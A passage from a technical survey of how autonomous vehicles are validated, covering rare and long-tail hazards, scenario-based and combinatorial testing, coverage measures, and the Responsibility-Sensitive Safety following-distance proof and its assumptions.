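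so if one example in a million is useful, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times larger. The published version, Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describes this as exponential growth, which sounds worse than it is. They measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so the variance simply grows in proportion to 1/ρ. But ρ also falls as the vehicle improves, which makes each further improvement harder to learn.

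Perception has the same difficulty. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for training on unbalanced data usually work when common objects outnumber rare ones by less than 1,000 to 1, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. Misclassifying an object in one video frame may do no harm, but misclassifying it in many consecutive frames may cause a crash, and such a run of errors is much rarer than a single error.

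The rarity of dangerous events and the large number of variables each make the other harder to deal with. Importance sampling can make rare events more frequent in a test, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most methods based on it handle only short scenes with few road users. Deep learning copes better with many variables, but it needs examples of the rare events.

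### The long tail

In the abstract of his position paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on may never achieve acceptable safety if surprises have a "heavy tail". In such a distribution, also called a long tail, there are so many types of rare event that they are common when taken together.

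Suppose there are a million types of hazard that a vehicle would mishandle, and it meets each of them once in 10 billion miles on average. It then meets one of them every 10,000 miles. If a type occurs at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that a test of t miles includes it at least once is

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose there are a million equally common types of dangerous situation, and a vehicle meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. In a test of 100 million miles, the vehicle has around 10,000 dangerous encounters, nearly all of different types. Its chance of meeting any given type is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. If the developers fix every type the vehicle has met, about 990,000 remain, and the vehicle now meets one every 10,100 miles instead of every 10,000.

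In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two vehicles that initially look identical because each has one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first has 100 types of surprise and the second has 100,000.

| Hazard types | Miles per encounter with any one type | Test miles | Share of types met | Miles between encounters, before and after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 1 billion | Nearly all | 1 million, then almost none left |
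| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1% | 1 million, then 1.01 million |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 100 million | 1% | 10,000, then 10,100 |

Early progress in testing can be misleading because a real vehicle would face both common and rare hazards. Suppose that once every 1,000 miles a vehicle meets a hazard it would mishandle, and that a few hundred common types account for 90% of these encounters. Testing soon reveals those types, and fixing them cuts the rate to once every 10,000 miles. If the other 10% come from a million rare types, the next 100 million miles of testing and fixing lower the rate by only 1%. Halving it would take about 7 billion miles.

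These calculations favour the developer, because they assume that one encounter is enough to fix a type of hazard permanently. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn of the "pesticide paradox", in which a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. It may still have others that appear under very slightly different conditions. Fixing a neural network is also harder than fixing ordinary software. As Wiesbrock explains, engineers cannot find a line of code at fault, because the network's behaviour depends on many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. They have to retrain it, and that can fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

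Liu and Feng object to the emphasis on the tail because they think the essential problem is that dangerous events are rare, whatever the shape of the distribution. They are right about measuring a crash rate, since the two vehicles in Koopman's comparison start with the same rate and would need equally long tests. But the shape matters a great deal for improving a vehicle, because a billion miles of testing and fixing greatly improves one of them and barely changes the other.

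### How long the tail is

Nobody has counted the types of hazard on real roads, so it is uncertain whether they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and in Koopman's 2018 slides the phrase "Heavy Tail Distribution" is followed by a question mark. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law, a typical heavy-tailed curve, describes the random variation in both human and automated driving, including its rare extremes. They think simulations often produce unrealistic collision rates largely because they represent those extremes badly. The result supports a heavy tail in how drivers behave, but it doesn't show how many kinds of hazard exist, because unusually hard braking, for example, is an extreme form of a common action rather than a new kind of hazard.

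Attempts to list the hazards suggest there are a great many. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, compiled the factors they had found relevant to validation and said that no such list was likely to be complete. The road users and objects on their list include funeral processions, draft animals, street dining, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft.

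In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) took a more systematic approach, combining a structured list of things found on and around roads with words such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding". With help from GPT-4 and GPT-5, he produced about 100 hazardous conditions this way. He then searched for videos and images of them, and found so many other hazards that the catalogue grew to 347. Most of the hazards therefore came from footage of real roads, despite the earlier attempt to think of them in advance.

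Manholes alone account for a dozen examples, including a bouncing cover, a surge of water, a fire and a person climbing out. Such events can be rare for each driver but common in a city. The New York City Fire Department sent out crews for manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018, or about once a day.

Czarnecki's catalogue does not measure the tail. People share striking videos more than dull ones, and he warns that the number of recordings does not indicate how often a hazard occurs. People might also divide hazards into types differently, with one person putting all manholes in a single category and another using twelve.

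### Impossible and unlikely combinations

Many of the trillion combinations cannot occur or do not matter. Li and colleagues give a small example with three kinds of weather, two kinds of road and three manoeuvres, which makes 18 combinations. A car cannot turn left on a straight road with no junction, which rules out three combinations and leaves 15. Such rules remove far more in a larger ODD, but removing even 99.9% of 1.1 trillion combinations leaves 1.1 billion, which would take about 2,100 years to test at one minute each.

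Irrelevant combinations are harder to remove safely. The type of road surface probably has no effect on whether a camera sees a traffic light, so testing every surface with every light seems wasteful. Combinatorial testing uses this idea by covering all pairs or triples of values instead of all full combinations. However, someone has to judge which conditions affect one another, and the interactions can be surprising. Koopman gives an example in which every part of the scene is familiar, but the right behaviour depends on how the parts fit together. A person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign.

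Narrowing the ODD reduces the count much more. If a developer cuts each of the 20 attributes from four values to two, 1.1 trillion combinations become about a million, and one car could test them in two years. Skoglund and colleagues argue for this reason that a precise ODD can substantially reduce the physical testing a system needs. However, a vehicle with a narrower ODD can work in fewer places and at fewer times.

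But developers can restrict only the conditions they have thought of. Koopman and Fratrik say that validation needs much more than geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area. A vehicle confined to New York avoids mountain passes but still encounters manholes. Restricting location does help somewhat, because likely hazards vary from place to place. Czarnecki notes that people riding on the roof of a van may be fairly common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa but are an edge case in North America.

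Another objection is that some situations are more common than others, so testers can start with the common ones. Suppose that each of the 20 attributes has its usual value 90% of the time, independently of the others, and one of three unusual values the rest of the time. Only about 425,000 combinations have four or fewer unusual values, but they make up 96% of driving, and one car could test them all in less than ten months.

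The 2-million-year figure is therefore not a valid estimate of useful work. The remaining 4% of driving still matters because the safety standard is so high. If the vehicle caused one death per million miles in those conditions and none anywhere else, its overall rate would be one death per 23 million miles, about four times the human rate. Unusual conditions also tend to occur together, as when a storm brings darkness, standing water and broken traffic lights, so assuming they are independent can make the dangerous combinations seem rarer than they are.

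### Handling situations that nobody has tested

No human driver has practised every situation either. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. Koopman agrees that drivers eventually meet something completely new and usually cope. They can extrapolate from what they know about the world, and when something seems wrong, they can slow down to give themselves time to think.

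This is the strongest objection to the long-tail argument, because the number of hazard types depends on the vehicle as well as the road. A ladder, a sofa and a fallen tree are three types of hazard for a car that has to recognise each object first, but only one type for a car that keeps clear of anything solid in its path. If better generalisation reduced the million types to 1,000, and the vehicle still met one every 10,000 miles, each type would occur once in 10 million miles. A test of 100 million miles would then include each type ten times on average, and the developers would find nearly all of them.

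Showing that a vehicle generalises this well is difficult. With conventional software, engineers can often reason about what happens between two test points. For example, they can show that if a car stops in time at 20 mph and at 30 mph, it will also stop in time at 25. They have much less basis for such reasoning with a neural network that recognises objects. Koopman's 2018 slides include images in which a network no longer recognised a bus after researchers made changes that a person would hardly notice.

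Those alterations were deliberate, but ordinary scenes caused similar failures. In other examples from the slides, perception software missed a person standing next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Koopman's team also found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. These systems are old, and their particular faults are weak evidence about current ones. They still show why a tester cannot assume that a network will handle two scenes the same way just because they look alike to a person.

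More training data may help only slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a simple network that learns from many common situations and a long tail of rare ones. In the common situations, more than one response is correct, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The network sees only one choice each time, so these examples push its parameters in random directions. After T training examples, a rare case with probability p has contributed a signal of about pT, while the noise has grown to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. For the signal to stand out, the network needs at least about

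T = 1 / (d × p²)

examples. A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data.

Both authors work at Mobileye, which sells driving technology and promotes its own solution to this problem. Their model also lets the correct response to each rare case be chosen at random, so learning one response doesn't help with the next. Real hazards have more in common, since braking is a sensible response to most large objects in the road. The result shows how hard learning becomes when rare cases have nothing in common, but it doesn't establish how much real cases share.

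Liu and Feng suggest that large language models and vision-language models, which are trained on far more than driving data, could supply some of the reasoning that people use in new situations. Czarnecki tried using vision-language models to label his hazard videos, but they frequently misidentified objects or missed important cues, especially in fast or unusual scenes, so he still needed people to check the results. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test that on hazards that were not in the model's training data.

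### Evidence without a complete list

Nobody can list and test every situation, but testers can demonstrate safety using a random sample, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without asking every voter. Suppose a vehicle handles all of 299 unfamiliar hazards chosen at random from those it would meet on the road. By the same formula as for failure-free miles, testers can be 95% confident that it would mishandle fewer than 1% of such hazards, however many types there are.

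Showing that the vehicle matches the human death rate is more demanding and requires many more tests. If the vehicle meets an unfamiliar hazard every 10,000 miles and every mistake is fatal, it can make only one mistake in about 9,200 encounters to match that rate. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 27,600 encounters without a failure. Mistakes are usually not fatal, which would reduce the number of encounters needed, but Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, considers failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour currently unachievable with AI components.

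Hazards are also hard to sample at random. A catalogue built from shared videos over-represents spectacular events, and one built from engineers' ideas omits hazards they didn't think of. If a vehicle passes 27,600 tests drawn from such a catalogue, it has shown that it can handle that catalogue, but the testers still need a separate argument that the road is no harder.

The vehicle can rely less on generalisation if it recognises an unfamiliar situation and slows down, stops or asks a person for help. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants for this. Koopman considers them essential for general service at present, but warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations where they need help. The assistant also needs enough time to understand the scene, so stopping to ask is reasonable at a confusing road closure but doesn't help when a ladder is sliding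 off the pickup ahead.

Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases, though not necessarily all, for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if anyone can reach it at all. Deciding when developers have caught enough is also a statistical problem. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note that scenario-based testing still has no settled way to determine when testers should stop, how much risk then remains, or how much each repair has reduced it.

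## Choosing scenarios and measuring how much of the domain they cover

Most miles in a road test are uneventful, so developers also use scenario-based testing. They select a limited set of scenarios, run them in simulation, on a track or on the road, and work out how much of the ODD the set covers. A close cut-in that might occur by chance only once in thousands of miles takes a minute to simulate. Choosing the scenarios is the hard part, because a vehicle can pass every test in a badly chosen set and still be dangerous.

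### From recorded traffic to a pass or fail

PEGASUS, a German research project, developed this approach for Level 3 driving on motorways and published its method in 2019. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes the method as a way to reduce an enormous range of possible tests to a manageable number of logical scenarios. Engineers start with the project's six layers, from road geometry to digital information, and decide which conditions in each layer matter.

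They then extract scenarios from recordings of real traffic. The HighD dataset, for example, was filmed by drones at six sites on German motorways and contains the paths of more than 100,000 vehicles over more than 40,000 km of driving. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test. Their software searched for ten categories of scenario, such as following a vehicle that holds a steady speed, and found more than 200,000 examples.

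All the recorded cut-ins make up one logical scenario. Measuring the speeds and gaps in each cut-in gives a range for every quantity and shows how often each value occurs. Hungar (2021) explains in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* that a finite number of logical scenarios can supply all the potentially relevant concrete tests once engineers fill in the values.

Engineers run these tests in simulation, on proving grounds and in traffic. Road tests are still necessary, partly because they can reveal scenarios missing from the catalogue, as Schallau and Naujokat (2022) note in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*. ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, takes a similar approach.

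Every test also needs a pass criterion. "No collision" is the simplest, but a car that misses by a few centimetres would pass, so engineers may add a minimum distance. They also have to decide how to score a cut-in so close that no driver could have avoided a crash.

Even with a clear criterion, a test can lose its value when the software changes. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a lane change into a gap between two cars. One version of the software enters the gap and comes too close to the car in front, so the test exposes a fault. A more cautious version passes by staying in its own lane, but the engineers learn nothing about how it changes lanes. Hauer and colleagues therefore want new concrete tests for every version, concentrated on the extreme cases within each type of scenario.

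The last step is to turn passes and fails into a claim about the whole ODD. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, think current practice falls short here because many test methods search for failures, which helps developers improve a system but doesn't support a general claim about the rest of the domain. They prefer tests spread across the space of scenarios, with a measure of how much of that space the tests cover.

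### Covering pairs and triples of conditions

An ODD with 20 attributes, each with four possible values, has about 1.1 trillion combinations. Instead of testing them all, combinatorial interaction testing covers every combination of values within each small group of attributes. In pairwise (2-way) testing, each value of each attribute appears at least once with each value of every other attribute. The tests will include fog with a roundabout, fog with heavy traffic, and a roundabout with heavy traffic, but may never combine all three.

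Twenty attributes with four values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 3,040 value pairs to cover. Each test fixes all 20 attributes and covers 190 value pairs, so at least 3,040 / 190 = 16 tests are needed. The mathematician Colbourn gives a general lower bound of vᵗ tests for covering all t-way combinations of attributes with v values each.

Thirty-two tests are enough to cover every value pair among the 20 attributes. They are built from a standard 16-test design that covers every value pair among five four-valued attributes exactly once. The 20 attributes go in a grid with four rows and five columns, and each attribute's values are numbered from 1 to 4. In the first 16 tests, all attributes in a column take the same number, and the design sets the numbers for the five columns. These tests cover every value pair for attributes in different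 columns. In the next 16 tests, all attributes in a row take the same number, and the design sets the numbers for the four rows. These tests cover the remaining pairs, which are between attributes in the same column.

Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the smallest possible size is generally unknown, so published tables list the smallest sizes found so far. For 4-way coverage of ten attributes with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests. Doubling the number of attributes to 20 increases the array by only 62%, to 6,015 tests, while testing every combination would take 3.7 quadrillion.

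The method relies on each failure having few causes. NIST's web page *Autonomous Systems* (last updated June 2026) reports that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. It gives the example of a fatal car crash that required four: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST also quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which 3-way tests found every type of fault. Random tests and tests guided by a search algorithm did not do so in every experiment.

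*A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis* (Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez, 2021) applied the method to a table of driving conditions in ISO 21448. The table has 12 elements, such as climate, road shape and lighting, each with 4 to 16 values.

| Coverage | Combinations to examine | Lower limit from Colbourn's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 elements together | 169,554,739,200 | 169,554,739,200 |
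| 4-way | 55,075 | 50,176 |
| 3-way | 4,032 | 3,584 |
| 2-way | 266 | 256 |

These sets are close to the smallest possible. Each combination describes only a setting, so engineers still have to build it in a simulator and stage events in it.

Madala and colleagues also simulated a cut-in ahead of a Level 2 car with cruise control and lane keeping. They used two values each for worn road markings, wetness and puddles, five for the number of other vehicles, and 16 for the car's starting position. Running every combination took 640 tests and 225 minutes, while pairwise coverage took 80 tests and 104 minutes. The full set produced 63 collisions and the pairwise set 10, but both pointed to the same two root causes.

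This is weaker support for pairwise testing than it seems. The collisions happened at two starting positions, 800 and 1,000, regardless of the other values, so sixteen tests, one for each position, would have found both. No failure depended on a combination of conditions, so the experiment could not show whether pairwise tests find such failures. The researchers had also switched off collision avoidance in both cars to reduce the number of runs.

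### What t-way tests leave out

Madala and colleagues illustrate their method with four kinds of weather, three road conditions and three times of day. Pairwise coverage reduces the 36 combinations to 12. Three of the 12 include rain: by day on a wet road, at night with puddles, and at dusk on a dry road. The set includes rain on a dry road, which hardly ever happens, but omits rain at dusk on a wet road, which is common and difficult for cameras. Testers can add rules to exclude impossible combinations, but pairwise coverage does not guarantee that any particular combination of weather, road condition and time of day will be included.

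Engineers therefore have to choose t well. Madala and colleagues set it to the largest number of attributes that depend on one another. Experts identify these dependencies by hand, and Madala and colleagues warn that missing one can leave out important tests. They report that in ordinary software, testing 2-way interactions exposes about 62% to 97% of faults and testing 4-way interactions exposes 96% to 100%, but nobody has yet established similar figures for autonomous vehicles.

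The white truck crash shows how much this choice can matter. If each of its four factors had four values, there would be 256 combinations. The 32 pairwise tests can cover at most 32 of them, so they have at most a one-in-eight chance of including the crash's combination. A 4-way set would include it, but only if someone had listed truck height and angle as attributes.

Wiesbrock's objection to unrepresentative tests applies here too, since a pairwise set gives black ice about as many tests as dry tarmac.

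### Covering ranges of speeds and distances

For speeds and distances, testers have to pick points from a continuous range. In Madala and colleagues' cut-in tests, starting positions ran from 500 to 2,000 in steps of 100. The car crashed at 800 and 1,000 but narrowly avoided crashing at 900. With steps of 200, the testers would have tried 700, 900 and 1,100, and found no collisions.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger measure coverage of a range by how much real traffic falls within the tested parts. They start from the probability distribution of each quantity, f(x), which engineers can estimate from recordings. A test value that represents the section from a to b contributes the area under the curve:

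P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Suppose that 30% of recorded cut-ins have a gap of 60 to 80 feet and that 20% have a closing speed of 5 to 10 mph. If the two quantities are independent, a test that represents both ranges covers 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of the logical scenario. The total coverage is the sum of what each test covers.

That total can reach 100% with very crude tests. One test at a gap of 30 feet might represent every gap from 15 to 45 feet. If the cars close at 12 feet per second, the ADS has 2.5 seconds at 30 feet but only 1.25 seconds at 15, so a pass at 30 feet is poor evidence for the tightest cases. Weissensteiner and Stettinger measure this discretisation error with the variance, a standard measure of spread:

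total variance = variance within sections + variance between the chosen values

The variance within sections reflects how far real events lie from the test values that represent them. If all values in a range are equally likely, dividing it into j equal sections leaves 1/j² of the total variance within them, so ten sections leave 1%. When some values are more common than others, a clustering algorithm can place more test values among the common ones and reach the same variance with fewer tests than equal sections would need.

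They tried this on two logical scenarios at a real intersection, using recorded paths from the INTERACTION dataset. Each scenario had four variables: another road user's speed, heading, position across the lane and time of arrival. Using the recorded distributions instead of treating all values as equally likely cut the number of tests by 83.23% in one scenario and 75.89% in the other. The larger reduction came mostly from a close link between heading and lane position, which ruled out many unrealistic combinations.

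Weissensteiner and Stettinger also propose two acceptance criteria, a minimum coverage and a maximum variance, and combine them in an example formula:

required coverage = 1 − 1 / (250r + 10)

Here r is the residual risk from coarse sampling, which falls as the sections become finer. A residual risk of 0.02, which corresponds to 50 equal sections, requires coverage of at least 93.3%. Even with infinitely fine sampling, the formula requires 90%. The formula is intended as a simplified illustration, and its constants do not come from crash data.

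The example measures how well the test values represent recorded traffic. It includes no driving system, so it does not show that the smaller sets would find as many failures. Weighting by frequency could even make failures harder to find. If 5% of cut-ins have a dangerously small gap, a tester could leave out all of them and still exceed the 93.3% threshold.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

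Recordings can supply realistic ranges only for the kinds of scenario they contain. Hauer and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem to estimate when engineers have collected enough recordings. The problem is often explained as working out how many football stickers a child has to buy, one at a time, to complete an album. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker, and each type of scenario to a space in the album. The estimate is difficult because nobody knows how many types of scenario there are.

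Their solution is to add an imaginary scenario type that stands for one not yet discovered. Engineers sort their recordings into known types and count how often each occurs. They then assign the imaginary type a probability and scale down the others so that the total remains 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many scenarios give a 95% chance of including every type. If the engineers have recorded more than that and found nothing new, they can stop.

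When the known types are all fairly common, the formula for failure-free miles gives the same answer, with the probability p of the undiscovered type in place of the crash rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Probability of the undiscovered type | Scenarios needed, by the formula | Hauer and colleagues' simulation with 15 known types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 29,966 |
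| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 332,544 |

The two columns should agree in every row, so the last simulated figure is probably about 11% too high. When some known types are rare, the simulation gives a higher number than the formula. For an invented city distribution with 30 types, some with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the simulation gave 46,007 scenarios even when the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 1,000.

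These probabilities correspond to fairly short driving distances. The HighD recordings contain about eight scenarios per mile, so a scenario type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 turns up every 12,500 miles on average. But a type that occurred only once in 92 million miles would match the human death rate by itself if it killed someone each time. Engineers would need about 275 million miles of data to have a 95% chance of recording it once, the same distance that the road test without a death requires. Collecting recordings is still easier than testing, because humans can drive the cars and most of the data remains useful after a software update.

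The calculation also assumes that the recordings are a fair and independent sample of the ODD. Hauer and colleagues warn against using data from a single straight 10 km stretch of motorway, which could satisfy the stopping rule and still lack most of the scenarios that occur elsewhere.

De Gelder and colleagues look at gaps of another kind, where a database contains a type of scenario but not under all the relevant conditions. They attach tags to each scenario, such as "another vehicle on the left", and count how many scenarios in each category have each tag. With a target of n examples for every pairing of a category and a tag,

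coverage = sum of min(n, count) over all pairings / (n × number of pairings)

Suppose there are two scenario categories, cut-ins and sudden braking, and two tags, rain and darkness, with a target of ten scenarios for each combination. If the database has 25 cut-ins in rain, 10 cut-ins in darkness, 4 cases of braking in rain and none in darkness, coverage is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0) / 40, or 60%. The 15 cut-ins in rain beyond the target don't count, so a developer cannot raise the score by collecting more scenarios for a combination that has already met its target.

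On the HighD data, with 18 tags and ten categories, coverage was 100% at a target of ten and fell when the target was much higher. All the tags described vehicles and their movements, so the 100% score does not measure coverage of rain or darkness. Schallau and Naujokat similarly divide the number of scenario classes observed by the number possible in their model. Because the list of missing classes can be too long to be useful, they also list pairs of features that never occurred together.

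### Newer measures

Several recent methods aim to measure coverage in complicated traffic or at large scale. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph in which each node is a road user and each link means that one vehicle is following, beside or facing another. They wrote 18 small patterns by hand, including a cut-out, where the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. They then used software to search for these patterns in 17,000 real scenes from six US cities in the Argoverse 2 dataset and in 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator.

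The patterns covered 62% of the nodes overall. Cut-outs at intersections appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, while simple car-following was more common in the simulator (42.3% against 31.8%). A developer who tested only in these simulated scenes would have missed much of the difficult city traffic. The researchers generated the simulated traffic with their own script, and another script might do better. They also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together on a kind of map. This could reveal gaps without handwritten patterns, but they used it mainly for visual checks and gave no coverage figure from it.

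Wiesbrock's method adds probabilities to the description of an ODD. There are too many combinations of conditions to specify each probability by hand, so the modeller states how common each condition is on its own and how some conditions affect others, and algorithms work out the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions and use ordinary statistics to decide when they have enough cases. The modeller should keep subdividing conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, although Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible. The worked example is an automatic train, whose surroundings are simpler than a city street. A sample in realistic proportions contains few rare events, just as ordinary driving does, so it is better for estimating a failure rate than for finding unusual hazards.

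Labelling recordings is a practical problem for large fleets. A person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one short scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro. The researchers used 90,000 scenes from Nuro's vehicles and 68 types of traffic conflict from an American study of human drivers. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed.

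SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. The reference labels came mostly from an expert-designed automated tool, so both scores measure agreement with that tool more than with human judgement. SCOUT's average precision was 0.82, so nearly one in five of the conflicts it reported was wrong. These errors hardly affect a coverage estimate for common conflicts, but a few false labels for a rare conflict could make a dataset seem to include a situation it lacks.

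*Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), Nuro's own account, shows a synthetic scene that the company generated from a written description because its data lacked that situation. This method quickly adds missing situations to the tests, but a generated scene is useful only if it resembles what the car's sensors would record on a real road.

### Coverage depends on the list

A coverage percentage depends on the choice of what counts as 100%. De Gelder and colleagues show this with another of their measures, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Their ten categories covered about 75% of the moments in the HighD data. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted a category. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would raise the score to 100% without any change to the recordings.

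The coupon-collector rule can also fail when the list of scenario types is fixed. One of Hauer and colleagues' city distributions comes from US government driving data that earlier researchers had sorted by hand into six types. Because every recording had to go into one of the six, more driving could not have produced a seventh, and the list would have met the stopping rule even if other types occurred on the road.

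De Gelder and colleagues cite the requirement that 100% coverage should be achievable under realistic conditions. Counting concrete scenarios can't meet this requirement, because their number is virtually infinite. Testers therefore have to group scenarios into types, and the grouping can hide a hazard. For example, a pickup that cuts in with a ladder over its tailgate would count as one more cut-in. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's graphs, the pickup would be a node of the type "vehicle", like any other car or truck.

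Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared existing test methods and concluded that many are ineffective, invalid or both. Lists are still useful because they keep developers from overlooking what others already know, which is why Koopman and Fratrik published theirs. A low coverage score is therefore more informative than a high one. Engineers can use the shortage of cut-outs at simulated intersections to decide what to add next, but a score of 100% shows only that they have covered everything on their list.

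Footage of real roads more than tripled the length of Czarnecki's first list of road hazards, which gives a rough idea of how much a list can miss. Before then, a developer who had tested every hazard on the list could have reported full coverage.

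## Formal proof and dividing the domain into smaller parts

A test checks one combination of speeds and gaps, but a proof can cover every combination in a range, including those nobody thought to test. A well-known attempt to apply formal proof to road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Mobileye researchers proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

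The aim of RSS is a car that never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS expresses this aim as five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

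### A provably safe following distance

To obey the first rule, a car needs to know how large a gap is safe. Suppose that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates during that time before braking to a stop. The cars will not touch if the gap between them is at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

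Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is the weakest braking it will apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) and the rear car has a response time of half a second. The other values are a = 2.94 m/s², b = 5.89 m/s² and B = 9.81 m/s². The rear car covers 12.9 metres before it starts to brake and another 59.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 31.9 metres, so the safe gap is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.

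The proof extends this calculation to a whole journey. The rear car can hit the front car only after the gap falls below d. At that point, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to start braking at b or harder within ρ seconds. Since the gap was safe a moment earlier, the car either stops in time or restores a safe gap. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

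A vehicle using RSS considers each neighbouring car separately and obeys the strictest limit. Adding a second car to the city-street cut-in raised the number of concrete scenarios from 84,672 to 448 million, but under RSS the second car adds only one more pair of cars to check. Similar rules cover sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and the RSS paper proves that nobody would collide if all road users followed them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof of the rules for movement along a lane, and a way to carry the proof over to working code.

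Developers can use RSS without proving anything about the neural network that normally drives the car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a monitor checks the RSS condition while the main system drives. If the condition fails, the monitor hands control to a much simpler program that makes the proper response, then returns control to the main system once the situation is comfortably safe.

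### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. A larger B makes the assumption less likely to fail but requires more cautious driving. If B is infinite, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. The RSS paper proposes that regulators choose such values.

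RSS also allows some crashes that injure people. It lets a car with a green light drive as though a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits them without breaking an RSS rule. A fleet could therefore follow RSS perfectly and still have a crash rate above the human benchmark, so the proof cannot replace measuring that rate.

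In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) reported a flaw in the formula itself, found during a project funded by Intel. The formula compares only where the two cars would stop. A rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is further back. If the rear car brakes at 9.81 m/s² and the front car at 2.94 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the original formula requires no gap and the corrected one requires 1.4 metres.

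Uncertainty about the road is a bigger problem. Hills, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes change how quickly a car can stop, and in snow the front car may brake on a cleared strip while the rear car's tyres are on ice. If the rear car can brake at only 0.49 m/s², the safe gap in the example rises to 695 metres. A car that always kept that gap would be useless in ordinary traffic, but keeping only 40.5 metres on ice would give no guarantee of safety.

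The proof also takes the measured speeds and distances as correct. If the perception software misses a stopped lorry, the monitor has no reason to brake. The RSS paper's answer is to build three sensing systems that use different technology and take a majority vote. Let p be the chance per hour that any one of them makes a dangerous mistake of a given type, either missing a danger or reporting a false one. The chance that the vote is dangerously wrong is then at most

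6cp²

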